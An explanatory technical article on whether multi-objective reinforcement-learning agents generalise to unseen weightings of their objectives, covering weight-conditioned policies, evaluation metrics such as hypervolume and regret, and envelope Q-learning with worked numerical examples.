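# Whether multi-objective reinforcement-learning agents generalise to objective combinations never seen in training, and how this is tested

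## What a multi-objective agent learns, and what an unseen combination is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and the total reward the agent collects by following a policy is that policy's return. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to raise the expected return.

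Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with several. A robot might earn one reward for speed and another for saving energy. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who may want speed in an emergency and economy in routine operation. The agent has to learn before anyone knows which of the two the owner will want. At run time the owner states a trade-off and the agent should act on it. Whether it still does so when the trade-off never came up in training depends a good deal on what "never came up" means, and we need a few definitions to pin that down.

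### Return vectors, weights and the policies worth keeping

A multi-objective agent receives a reward vector at each step, with one entry per objective, and summing these vectors over time gives the policy's return vector. Unlike single numbers, two return vectors often have no clear order. For example, a policy that earns (10, 1) does better on the first objective than one that earns (1, 10), but worse on the second. Choosing between them requires deciding how much each objective counts.

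A combination of objectives is usually written as a weight vector, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 (many papers call it a preference). The agent's score is the weighted sum of its returns, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, where Vᵢ is the return on objective i. The set of all weight vectors is called the simplex. For two objectives it is a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and for three it is a triangle. At each corner, one objective has all the weight.

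Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that when objectives are combined as a weighted sum, weighting the totals at the end gives the same answer as weighting each reward when it arrives. If the weights are fixed and known, the problem therefore becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. Multi-objective methods become useful when the weights are not known until after planning. The survey's example is a public transport system that has to limit both travel delays and pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes every day. Computing a new plan each morning may be infeasible, so the planner prepares a set of policies in advance that includes a best policy for every possible price.

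The set only needs policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so no sensible user would want the dominated policy. The return vectors of the undominated policies make up the Pareto front. If users combine the objectives only through weighted sums, a convex coverage set is enough, because it contains a best policy for every possible weight vector.

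Suppose that an agent could learn three policies, with these return vectors:

- A = (10, 1)
- B = (1, 10)
- C = (7, 7)

None of these policies dominates another. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, policy A scores 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w, policy B scores w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w, and policy C scores 7 for every w.

| w | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
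| 0 | 1 | 10 | 7 | B |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 7.75 | 7 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | C |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 3.25 | 7 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 7 | A |

B and C score equally when 10 − 9w = 7, which gives w = 1/3, and A and C score equally when 1 + 9w = 7, which gives w = 2/3. So B is best below 1/3, C between 1/3 and 2/3, and A above 2/3. Each policy's score is a straight line in w, so the best available score, which is the highest of these lines at each weight, is a convex, piecewise-linear function of w. Its kinks are at 1/3 and 2/3, where the best policy changes. All three policies belong to the convex coverage set because each is best for some weights.

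They would not if C were a little worse. With C = (5, 5), still undominated by A or B, the best score from A and B never falls below 5.5, so no weight would ever select C. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in this position, who likes a site that yields some of both minerals although each of the other two sites yields more of one. No setting of the weights expresses that owner's wish. (If the agent may toss a coin between A and B before each run, it averages (5.5, 5.5), which beats (5, 5) on both counts. That is little comfort to an owner who needs both minerals every time.)

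### One policy that takes the weights as an input

An agent could store A, B and C separately and look up the right one. With more objectives and longer tasks, the collection gets large, and much of the current research instead trains one weight-conditioned policy, a single neural network that receives the weights along with the state. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a network for tasks in which the weights change over time. Given the state and weights, it estimates each action's return on every objective. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, aimed to generalise over the entire space of preferences and evaluated their agent on unseen ones. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies the idea to controlling humanoid robots.

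*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure. The program draws a new weight vector for each episode (one complete attempt at the task), the policy takes those weights as input, and the update uses them to combine the several returns into one number. At test time the user supplies the weights without retraining the agent. Researchers usually report hypervolume (the size of the region of return space that the agent's solutions dominate) or expected utility (the weighted return averaged over test weights).

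The network therefore trains on a finite sample of weights and must infer what to do for the rest. In the example, it must learn from the sampled values of w a rule that switches abruptly from B to C and then from C to A.

### Five ways for a request to be new

The least novel kind of unseen combination is a weight between training weights. For example, an agent trained at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 has to interpolate when it is given w = 0.5.

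In extrapolation, the test weight lies outside the range of the training weights. Suppose training used only weights from 0 to 0.3. Policy B is best over that whole range, so the agent could do well in training without learning any other policy or even using its weight input. At w = 0.9, however, policy A is best.

An unseen combination can also include an objective that was absent from training. The robot's owner might now care about noise as well. Policies A, B and C each make some amount of noise, but no one recorded it, so the agent does not know the new third entry in their return vectors. A network built to take two weights also has no input for a third. Some methods avoid this by describing the reward to the network in another form. Others, such as successor features, store policies in a way that lets the agent re-score them under a new reward.

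A user may also make a request that is not a weighted sum, such as "at least 5 on both objectives" or "make the worse of the two as good as possible". C is the right answer to both. An agent could reach it by luck in the example, because C happens to be best at w = 0.5. If C were (5, 5), it would still be the right answer to the first request, but no weight would lead to it. Such requests are also harder to learn, because the score no longer adds up step by step. Suppose a user scores an agent by how far its worse objective falls short of 3. An agent that earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0) ends with (3, 3) and no shortfall, yet each step alone falls short by 3. Roijers and colleagues use these numbers to show that standard methods, which rely on adding up rewards, stop working once the scoring rule is nonlinear.

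The last kind combines a new environment with new weights. Changing the floor under the robot changes the return vectors, and therefore the switching weights. If C drops from (7, 7) to (6, 6), the range of weights where C is best shrinks from between 1/3 and 2/3 to between 4/9 and 5/9. An agent that learned the old thresholds will then choose wrongly at w = 0.4, even if it trained at that weight. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a small single-objective example in which an agent may have to cross a treadmill. At most treadmill speeds, a slight change in speed doesn't affect the best policy, but when the agent is barely faster than the treadmill, a slight increase changes the best policy altogether.

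### Why most new weights count as interpolation

Interpolation covers more ground than one might expect. Suppose that training included both corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then the weight vector (0.3, 0.7) is 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1), a mixture of two training weights, and the same trick works for any weight vector with any number of objectives. Write eᵢ for the corner that puts everything on objective i. Then

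w = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ,

and the mixing proportions are the weights themselves, which are non-negative and sum to 1 by definition. In geometric terms the simplex is the convex hull of its corners, the smallest convex region that contains them. (Papers in this field also use "convex hull" for the set of policies that are best at some weight, which is a different object.) Once every single-objective weight vector is in the training set, no weight vector lies outside the range. The rewards behave in the same way: Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, treats the weighted rewards as the convex hull of the single-objective ones.

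To test extrapolation, an experimenter must therefore withhold at least one corner of the simplex and some of the region around it. Drawing training weights at random from the whole simplex leaves almost nothing to extrapolate to. With two objectives and 1,000 uniform draws, the expected gap at each end of the range is about 0.001. A paper that trains this way and reports good results on "unseen" weights has tested only the mildest form of novelty, especially if there are just two objectives.

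Unseen combinations are a harder test when there are more objectives. A grid over the weight simplex in steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. The same number of training weights therefore covers a five-objective simplex much more sparsely, and a test weight can lie between training weights without being close to any of them.

### How interpolation can still fail

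Two things can go wrong between training weights, and the example contains both.

The best return vector can change abruptly with the weight. As w rises past 1/3, it jumps from (1, 10) to (7, 7), then stays there until 2/3. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) find in *SURF* that even in problems regular enough for the solution to move smoothly along the Pareto front, it moves at uneven speed as the weight changes. Evenly spaced weights can therefore produce many solutions in one stretch of the front and almost none in another.

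An agent that switches from B to C slightly late loses little. At w = 0.35, the best policy is C, which scores 7, but B still scores 6.85. Wang's analysis also relies on the fact that nearby weights have similar best scores. A network whose actions vary smoothly with its weight input can do worse, because it tends to blend the two policies near the switch, and a blend of two good behaviours may be bad. For example, if B steers left around a pillar and C steers right, averaging their actions steers the agent into the pillar.

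Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *GraphAllocBench*, a set of resource-allocation problems they built around a simulated city. They trained a weight-conditioned policy on weights drawn from the whole simplex. On three problems whose objectives change sharply, results varied more and the recovered fronts were worse than on a smooth baseline problem with the same links between resources and demands. They argue that large jumps between neighbouring points on the front are hard to predict from a smooth input. That seems plausible, but the three problems also have sparse rewards, which make learning harder on their own, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the jumps.

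The other failure is a missing policy. Training only at w = 0 and w = 1 gives an agent an incentive to learn B and A, but none to learn C. With only A and B, its best score at w = 0.5 is 5.5, about a fifth less than the 7 that C would earn. Tossing a coin between A and B also gives 5.5. Wang uses three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) to show that a guarantee covering the two single-objective rewards does not extend to their mixtures. The corner scores alone also don't determine the size of the loss. The curve of best scores is convex, so the best score at w = 0.5 cannot exceed 10, the average of the two corner scores, and A and B already secure 5.5. Even if the agent performs perfectly at both corners, the best possible score at w = 0.5 could be anywhere from 5.5 to 10.

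In this case the agent lacks the behaviour, but it may still have the information needed to find it. Wang studies an idealised learner that faces a finite number of states and can query a simulator for any state and action. The learner collects one dataset before it receives the weights, then computes a policy for them. The amount of data it needs to be near-optimal at every weight simultaneously grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives, and stops growing once that logarithm reaches the number of states. Data collected without knowing the weights can therefore be enough to find C, provided that the learner plans afresh for each request. This guarantee does not cover a neural network that must produce C directly from its weight input, because the network does no such planning.

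Training data can also lose coverage of intermediate weights even when the program requests them. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) examines a popular method of reusing old experience, which replaces the weights the agent was given with the trade-off it actually achieved. For example, a simulated one-legged hopper that falls over after a few dozen steps has achieved some trade-off between speed and energy, but hardly one that anybody requested. Relabelling still records the episode under that trade-off, and after many short episodes the training data cluster in one part of the simplex. The method made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment and better in one. In the worst cases, the agent used the same narrow set of behaviours whatever weights it was given.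 Relabelling with a blend of three parts requested weights to one part achieved trade-off brought 16 of the 19 back to normal. Because the network learned from a much narrower range of weights than the program had requested, a test weight that counts as interpolation within the requested range may have been closer to extrapolation for the network.

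## How generalisation is measured, and what each measure misses

Whether failures like these show up in a published result depends on how the experimenter scores the agent. The usual scores can lead to very different conclusions about the same agent, and one of the most popular can stay at its maximum while the agent does the opposite of what the user asked.

### What happens in a test

The experimenter freezes the network and chooses a list of test weight vectors. For each one, the program gives the policy the vector, runs it for one or more episodes, adds up the reward on each objective, and stores the resulting return vector with the weights. It then reduces these pairs to a few numbers. Researchers usually repeat the experiment with several random seeds (starting values for the program's random choices) and report the mean and spread.

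*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from D4MORL, a benchmark of recorded trajectories from six simulated robot environments. It used three seeds and evenly spread test weights, with 501 weights for tasks with two objectives and 325 for a task with three. Neighbouring weights are 1/500 of the range apart for two objectives and 1/24 of a side apart on a triangular grid for three, so the three-objective test is about twenty times coarser in each direction. For one of their measures, Chen and colleagues drew 500 weights at random from the simplex and used five seeds for each.

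Individual papers add measures of their own, such as the coverage ratio and adaptation error for envelope Q-learning, or generalisation ratios for new environments. Most results rest on a handful of general measures, though, and the three policies A = (10, 1), B = (1, 10) and C = (7, 7) are enough to show how these behave. As before, w is the weight on the first objective. Consider five agents:

- The correct agent plays B below w = 1/3, C up to 2/3, and A above that.
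- The reversed agent plays A below 1/3, C up to 2/3, and B above that.
- The agent without C plays B below 1/2 and A above.
- The agent that fails at the end is correct up to w = 0.9, then falls back on C.
- The constant agent plays C whatever the weights.

| Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Mean utility | Worst-case regret | Episodic dominance against the correct agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
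| Correct | 55 | 45 | 8.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | 55 | 45 | 4.0 | 9 | 1/3 |
| Without C | 19 | 162 | 7.75 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Fails at the end | 55 | 45 | 7.745 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Constant | 49 | undefined | 7.0 | 3 | 1/3 |

No two columns rank the agents in the same way.

### Hypervolume and sparsity use only the return vectors

For a set P of return vectors and a reference point r, hypervolume is

HV(P) = volume of {z : r ≤ z ≤ p for some p in P},

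where ≤ has to hold on every objective. With two objectives, each return vector contributes a rectangle with one corner at r, and hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. Take r = (0, 0). C covers 7 × 7 = 49. A sticks out beyond it by a strip of 3 × 1 and B by a strip of 1 × 3, which makes 55. Without C, the other two rectangles cover 10 + 10 − 1 = 19.

This formula does not include the weights. The reversed agent produces the same three return vectors as the correct one, so it also gets 55, even though a user who cares only about the first objective receives 1 instead of 10. A high hypervolume therefore shows that the agent has a good range of behaviours and that some test weight produces each of them, but not that the right weight does. A's whole rectangle counts even if the agent produces A at only one of the 501 test weights. If each return vector comes from one noisy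 episode, the measure also favours lucky episodes.

The choice of reference point can greatly change the measured percentage loss in hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), losing C reduces the agent's hypervolume by 65%. Measured from (−10, −10), hypervolume falls from 355 to 319, a loss of only 10%. Chen and colleagues choose the reference point for each task from the range of possible returns, which is sensible but makes percentages from different tasks hard to compare. The number of objectives also affects the percentage. If every return, measured from the reference point, falls by a tenth, hypervolume falls by 19% with two objectives and by 41% with five.

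Hypervolume also counts policies that no weighted sum would select. For instance, adding a weaker C at (5, 5) would raise the hypervolume from 19 to 35. Counting such policies is useful if users may later set thresholds, but not if they only ever state weights.

Sparsity measures how far apart the solutions on the front lie. Yuan and colleagues sort the front's values on each objective separately, square the gaps between neighbours and add them up:

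SP(P) = 1/(|P| − 1) × Σᵢ Σₖ (Pᵢ(k) − Pᵢ(k+1))²,

where |P| is the number of solutions on the front and Pᵢ(k) is the k-th value in the sorted list for objective i. Lower is better. For A, B and C, the gaps on each objective are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2 × (9 + 36) = 90 and the sparsity is 45. Without C there is one gap of 9 on each objective, which gives 162.

A hole in the front raises sparsity, so sparsity is a natural check when part of the weight range was missing from training. However, the problem itself can have holes. The correct agent has a sparsity of 45 because there is no policy between B and C. Low sparsity can also be a bad sign, since an agent that does nearly the same thing for every weight has very small gaps. Yuan and colleagues found this when they compared ways of scaling the return targets that guide their agent. On one walking task, a crude scaling gave a sparsity of 0.04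 against 0.20 for their preferred method (in units of 10,000), but its hypervolume was also lower, at 4.02 million against 5.03 million. They attribute this to the agent producing similar solutions for different weights.

The extreme case is the constant agent, whose front has one point, so the formula above divides zero by zero. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Yang, Sun and Narasimhan of 2019) divides by |P| instead of |P| − 1. With this formula, the constant agent scores 0, the best possible value, and the correct agent scores 30 instead of 45. Comparing sparsity is informative only when the agents have similar hypervolume and both papers used the same formula.

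### Utility, regret and dominance keep the weights

Write V(w) for the return vector that the agent earns when it receives the weights w. Expected utility is

U = E_w[w · V(w)],

where E_w is the average over test weights, usually drawn uniformly from the simplex. Because each return vector is scored with the weights that the user actually gave, the reversed agent drops from 8.0 to 4.0.

The agent without C still has an expected utility of 7.75, although its hypervolume is about a third of the correct agent's. It loses utility only in the middle third of the range, where the loss averages 0.75 and peaks at 1.5, so its average loss over the whole range is 0.25. This agent is therefore nearly perfect by expected utility but poor by hypervolume, while the reversed agent is poor by expected utility but perfect by hypervolume. Expected utility is a much more accurate measure for a user who states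 weights and wants them followed.

An agent can still score well on expected utility without responding to the weights. The constant agent gets 7.0, or 87.5% of the maximum. When test weights are uniform, each objective has the same average weight, so a fixed policy's expected utility is the average of its returns across the objectives. The best fixed policy is therefore the one that is optimal at equal weights. Training one ordinary agent at equal weights takes little compute and provides a baseline for the multi-objective agent. Only the part of the multi-objective agent's score above that baseline is evidence that it uses its weight input to good effect.

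Regret compares the agent with the best policy at each weight, and worst-case regret takes the largest shortfall:

R_max = max_w [max_π w · V^π − w · V(w)].

Here V^π is the return vector of policy π, and the inner maximum is over all policies. The agent without C has its worst regret, 1.5, at equal weights. The reversed agent has a regret of 9 at either corner. A small worst-case regret is the strongest guarantee in the table, because it bounds the loss for every user, including those with unusual weights.

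Outside toy problems, nobody knows the best attainable score. A researcher can train a specialist at each test weight and use its score instead, but this takes a lot of computation, and a poorly trained specialist makes the agent look better than it is. Chen and colleagues do something similar when they normalise utility. At each weight, a random policy scores 0 and an expert trained with a single-objective algorithm scores 100. They then average the results, so their headline figures describe typical performance, not the worst case. A worst-case figure can also mislead if each weight gets only one noisy episode, because the largest of 501 shortfalls will often reflect bad luck. Rerunning the worst few weights is the obvious precaution.

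Chen and colleagues also use episodic dominance, which compares two algorithms directly. If g_X and g_Y are the return vectors that algorithms X and Y earn in an episode at weight w, then

ED(X, Y) = E_w[1 if w · g_X ≥ w · g_Y, otherwise 0].

The dominance of X over Y is the share of weights at which X does at least as well as Y. A high dominance shows that an advantage is widespread and doesn't come from huge wins at a few weights. Dominance doesn't measure the size of each win or loss, so an algorithm that wins narrowly at 90% of weights and collapses at the other 10% has a dominance of 0.9. Ties count in favour of the algorithm named first, so the agent without C has a dominance of 2/3 over the correct agent without beating it anywhere. Chen and colleagues put the rival algorithm first and their own second, so ties count against their own.

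### Measures that compare the agent with a target

Two recent measures assess whether the agent's return vector is the right one for the weights. Both need a target return vector for every test weight, and each has a risk in its design.

Yuan and colleagues introduced return deviation for weights that were missing from the training data. Let O be the set of return vectors that the agent earns in the missing region. A small neural network R_ψ takes a weight vector and predicts the best attainable return vector. Return deviation is the average squared distance between the two:

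RD(O) = 1/|O| × Σₖ ‖O(k) − R_ψ(wₖ)‖².

Yuan and colleagues trained the predictor used for scoring on the undominated trajectories in the complete expert dataset, before any data were removed. Its training data therefore covered the weights that were missing from the agent's data. If the predictor had learned from the same incomplete data as the agent, its targets in the missing region would have been extrapolations, and a low deviation would have shown only that the two networks extrapolated similarly.

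This protection has limits. The complete data don't cover every possible weighting of the objectives. Yang and colleagues report that in the data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the weight on the first objective runs only from 0.32 to 0.56, so a target outside that range would still require extrapolation. There may also be few trajectories to learn from. Yuan and colleagues warn that their predictor becomes inaccurate when undominated trajectories are sparse, as in the lower-quality amateur data. For Ant, a four-legged robot, Yang and colleagues count 65 undominated trajectories in the amateur data and only 102 in the expert data, so the predictor may be inaccurate on the expert data too.

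Even with a perfect predictor, the distance can be misleading. At w = 1/3, B and C are worth the same to the user, but if the target is C, an agent that plays B has a squared distance of 6² + 3² = 45. Beating the target also counts as an error, so at equal weights (8, 8) deviates from (7, 7) by as much as (6, 6) does. And because the targets always come from expert data, an agent trained on amateur data can show a large deviation because it had worse examples to learn from. A low return deviation therefore indicates that the agent behaves much as the experts did at the missing weights, but a high one may have one of these other causes rather than a failure to generalise.

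Return deviation and hypervolume can also rank methods differently. On the Hopper expert data with both ends of the weight range removed, MODULI has a slightly larger hypervolume than an older supervised method, 2.04 against 1.98 (in units of 10 million), but its return deviation is almost twice as high. A plausible explanation is that MODULI's front is better overall but its returns in the missing region are further from the experts', which hypervolume alone would not show.

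Yang and colleagues propose a preference alignment score for their agent, FP2. Given weights w, a target y* on the reference front and the agent's return vector y, it is

PAS = ½ × (1 + cos θ),

where θ is the angle between y* − w and y − w. The score is 1 when the two differences point the same way and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

Subtracting w from y is an odd operation, since weights have no units and returns do. It makes the score depend on the scale of the returns, even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the target is C and the agent plays B, the differences are (6.5, 6.5) and (0.5, 9.5), and the score is 0.87. Dividing all returns by 10 changes the differences to (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.4, 0.5), and the score to 0.56. Multiplying the original returns by 100 gives a score of 0.89.

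Yang and colleagues seem to have rescaled the returns before computing the score. Hopper's hypervolumes of about 20 million, measured from zero, imply returns in the thousands. Subtracting a weight of at most 1 barely changes the direction of a return vector that large, and two vectors without negative entries are never more than 90 degrees apart, so the score on raw returns could hardly fall below 0.5. Yet they report 0.43 for MODULI on Hopper with parts of the weight range removed. If they did rescale the returns, the subtraction matters a lot and the scores depend on the rescaling.

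The score also depends only on direction. At equal weights, an agent that earns (1, 1) where the target is (7, 7) gets a perfect 1, because both differences lie on the same diagonal. At (0.4, 0.4), just below the weight vector, its score is 0. For a stated scaling, the score can show that the agent's balance between objectives resembles the target's, but how much the agent earned has to be checked separately. The score is still useful because it can distinguish agents with similar hypervolumes. In the same Hopper test, FP2 and MODULI have nearly equal hypervolumes of 2.08 and 2.07, but alignment scores of 0.56 and 0.43. An earlier training stage of FP2 reaches an alignment score of 0.92 with a lower hypervolume of 2.01.

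### How an average dilutes a local failure

Most test lists cover the whole weight range, including the part that the agent trained on. If a fraction f of the test weights lies in the withheld region, the overall average is

M_all = (1 − f) × M_seen + f × M_withheld,

so a loss in the withheld region shrinks by a factor of f before it reaches the reported number.

Mean utility and hypervolume can hide a failure at the end of the weight range. Suppose the agent that fails there had no training weights above w = 0.9. In that region the best policy is A, with an average score of 9.55, but the agent scores 7, a loss of 27%. Only a tenth of the test weights lie there, so mean utility falls from 8.0 to 7.745, or about 3%. The agent without C has almost the same mean, though it fails in a different way and at different weights. Hypervolume does not fall, because the agent still plays A between w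 = 2/3 and w = 0.9, so A's rectangle counts in full. Of the general measures, only worst-case regret reacts strongly. It is 3, because the user at w = 1 gets 7 instead of 10.

When the hold-out is larger, the overall average dilutes a loss on unseen weights less. Yuan and colleagues removed 30% of the trajectories, and if about 30% of test weights fall in the gaps, a 10% loss there lowers the overall score by roughly 3%. Averaging across tasks can hide more. Chen and colleagues report the mean, the median and an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Discarding these scores limits the effect of outliers, but it can also completely hide an agent's failure on one task out of six.

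Scoring the held-out region separately solves this problem. Return deviation does this by design, and Yang and colleagues do it in one set of experiments. For Ant with gaps in the weight range, FP2's alignment score is 0.96 on the general test and 0.85 on the held-out regions alone. Hypervolumes can't be compared in the same way, because part of a front covers less area than the whole front even for a perfect agent. The correct agent in the example would get a hypervolume of 19 instead of 55 if tested only below 1/3 and above 2/3. A held-out hypervolume is therefore meaningful only when compared with another agent's on the same region.

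Scoring seen and unseen weights separately is harder when there is no clear boundary between them. Chen and colleagues train some agents on a few weight vectors, then average their scores over the whole simplex. Almost every test weight is new, so training weights can't inflate the average, but a test weight right beside a training weight counts as much as one far from all of them. Plotting regret against distance to the nearest training weight would show whether performance declines with distance.

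## One network for all weights: envelope Q-learning and its successors

The best-known experiments with weight-conditioned policies mostly test interpolation, because the training weights come from the whole simplex. They still show how one network can learn different policies for different weights, and how training can fail by producing the same policy for all of them.

### Replaying old experience under other weights

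Weights change what the agent should do, but not how the environment responds. If a robot takes a step that earns rewards of 2 and 5 on two objectives, the step is worth 3.5 at equal weights and 2.3 at weights (0.9, 0.1), but the robot ends up in the same place either way. A program can therefore record a step once and train the agent on it under many weights, a technique known as hindsight relabelling.

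Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the technique from earlier work on agents that had to reach different goals. They fed the weights to both the policy and the Q-function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a given state. For every recorded step, they added k copies, each with weights drawn uniformly at random.

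The main test was a particle that has to travel along a line from −90 to 0. It loses one point per time step and further points for using fuel. If only time counts, the best policy is to accelerate fully for half the distance and brake fully for the rest. As fuel gains weight, the particle should coast in between. The trained agent used less fuel and took longer as the weight on fuel rose, but it saved fuel by accelerating gently instead of coasting, so it came close to the optimum but did not reach it. The exception was a weight of 0 on time. The best policy there is not to move, but the agent kept up a small acceleration, so it used fuel without ever arriving. This failure occurs at the very end of the weight range, where the optimal travel time goes to infinity. A network whose output varies smoothly with the objective weights will probably fit this limit poorly, however many nearby weights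 it trains on.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* studies a harder case, in which the weights change while the agent is still learning. In its test game, Minecart, a cart mines two kinds of ore, sells them at a base and pays for fuel. The prices are the weights, and the possible prices fall into seven regions with different best policies. An agent that trains only on current prices may overwrite what it learned under earlier ones. The method therefore trains the network twice on each recorded step, once with the current weights and once with weights picked at random from those used earlier. It also keeps old episodes with widely spread return vectors, since recent episodes mostly come from policies that suit recent prices.

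### How envelope Q-learning works

Envelope Q-learning (Yang et al., 2019) lets an agent use what it learned under one set of weights to improve its behaviour under another. Its network outputs a vector Q(s, a, w) that estimates, for each objective, the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy for weights w.

Q-learning improves such estimates by looking one step ahead. The new target for an action is the reward it earned plus the discounted value of the best next action. The straightforward version for several objectives, which Yang and colleagues call the scalarised update, is

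y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w), where a\* maximises w · Q(s′, a, w) over actions a.

Here r is the reward vector and s′ is the next state. The envelope update searches over weights as well as actions:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* maximise w · Q(s′, a, w′) over actions a and weights w′.

The user's weights w still do the scoring. The other weights w′ only determine which of the network's estimates are available to score.

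The policies A = (10, 1), B = (1, 10) and C = (7, 7) show why this helps. Suppose the network has discovered C for w = 0.6, but its best estimate at w = 0.5 is still B. The scalarised update at w = 0.5 uses only the estimates for that weight, so it keeps B, which scores 5.5. The envelope update also evaluates the estimate for w = 0.6 at equal weights, where (7, 7) scores 7, and uses it as the target. The network then learns C at every weight where it is best, without the agent having to rediscover it each time. The agent must still discover C once, because the update cannot supply a policy that is missing at every weight.

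In practice, training proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws weights w. The agent usually takes the action with the highest w · Q and sometimes a random one, and the program stores each step.
2. For an update, the program takes a batch of stored steps, draws a fresh set of weights (32 in most of the experiments) and pairs every step with every one of them.
3. It computes the envelope target for each pair. Searching the whole simplex for w′ would be infeasible, so it searches only the weights it has just drawn.
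4. It adjusts the network to bring Q closer to the targets.

The relabelling in step 2 uses random weights, not the achieved trade-offs that Bonin and colleagues found harmful. This keeps the training weights spread out, but the recorded steps may still come from a narrow range of behaviour.

Step 4 uses two measures of error. The first, L_A, is the squared distance between the vectors y and Q. The second, L_B, is the difference between their weighted scores, |w · y − w · Q|. L_A is hard to minimise because the best return vector changes abruptly when a change in the weights makes a different policy best. L_B is smoother, but it gives the same error for any estimates with the same weighted score, such as (7, 7), (4, 10) and (14, 0), which all score 7 at equal weights. The program minimises (1 − λ)L_A + λL_B and slowly raises λ from 0 to 1. Early training therefore moves the estimates towards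 return vectors that the agent can achieve, and later training focuses on the score that the user cares about.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Yang and colleagues prove that repeated envelope updates lead to the best policy for every weight vector. They measure the distance between two sets of estimates as the largest difference in weighted score over all states, actions and weights. Each exact update multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most γ, which is less than 1, so the distance goes to zero.

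The distance compares only weighted scores, so the theorem doesn't determine which return vector the agent ends up with when two policies tie. At w = 1/3 it could be B or C, and the two are equally good for a user who has stated those weights.

The more serious limit is that the theorem assumes exact updates at every state, action and weight vector. For the sampled updates that the program makes, Yang and colleagues also assume that every weight vector is updated infinitely often, and they rely on relabelling to satisfy this. There are infinitely many weight vectors, so a finite training run cannot update them all, and the network has to estimate values for the rest. Yang and colleagues also point out that in ordinary Q-learning, if each round of network training ends within ε of the exact update, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ = 0.99. When the weights are an input,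 this bound holds only if each round is also within ε at weights the program never drew, so it assumes good generalisation and cannot be used to argue for it.

### Coverage ratio and adaptation error

Yang and colleagues score their agents in two main ways. The coverage ratio compares the return vectors that the agent produces with the convex coverage set. Precision is the share of the agent's return vectors that match one in the set, within a tolerance, and recall is the share of the set that the agent finds. The coverage ratio combines them:

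CR = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent with A and B but not C has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its coverage ratio is 0.8. Like hypervolume, the coverage ratio does not depend on the weights, so the reversed agent from the earlier table still scores 1.

Adaptation error includes them. It is the average over test weights of

|best score at w − agent's score at w| / best score at w.

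The adaptation error is about 0.04 for the agent without C and about 0.46 for the reversed agent. Dividing by the best score is a problem when that score is zero, which can happen in the first test environment.

### Four test environments

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a 10 × 11 grid looks for one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are further away, and each move scores −1 on the time objective. The standard version was designed to show the limits of weighted sums, so Yang and colleagues adjusted the treasure values to make each treasure the best choice for some weights.

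In Fruit Tree Navigation, the agent starts at the root of a binary tree and goes left or right at each branch until it reaches a fruit. The fruits differ in how much they contain of six nutrients, and each nutrient is an objective. A tree of depth 6 has 64 fruits, and each is the best choice for some weights.

| Method | Treasure: coverage ratio | Treasure: adaptation error | Fruit tree (depth 6): coverage ratio | Fruit tree (depth 6): adaptation error |
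|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (fitted Q-iteration) | 0.639 | 139.6 | 0.197 | 0.176 |
| Conditioned network, selected weights | 0.751 | 34.63 | not feasible | not feasible |
| Conditioned network, scalarised update | 0.989 | 0.165 | 0.914 | 0.016 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 0.994 | 0.152 | 0.987 | 0.006 |

The huge errors on Deep Sea Treasure are partly an artefact of measuring error relative to the best score. That score is negative when only time counts and positive when only treasure counts, so it passes through zero at some weight, and small losses near that weight give very large relative errors. The coverage ratios are easier to interpret, and they show that the treasure task is too easy to separate the two best methods.

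Among these tests, the agent in the second row of the table comes closest to training on few weights. It trained on at most 25 weight vectors, picked one after another by an outer loop, and found far fewer of the treasures than the same kind of network trained with random weights. The training procedures also differed in other ways, so the number of weights may not fully explain the gap.

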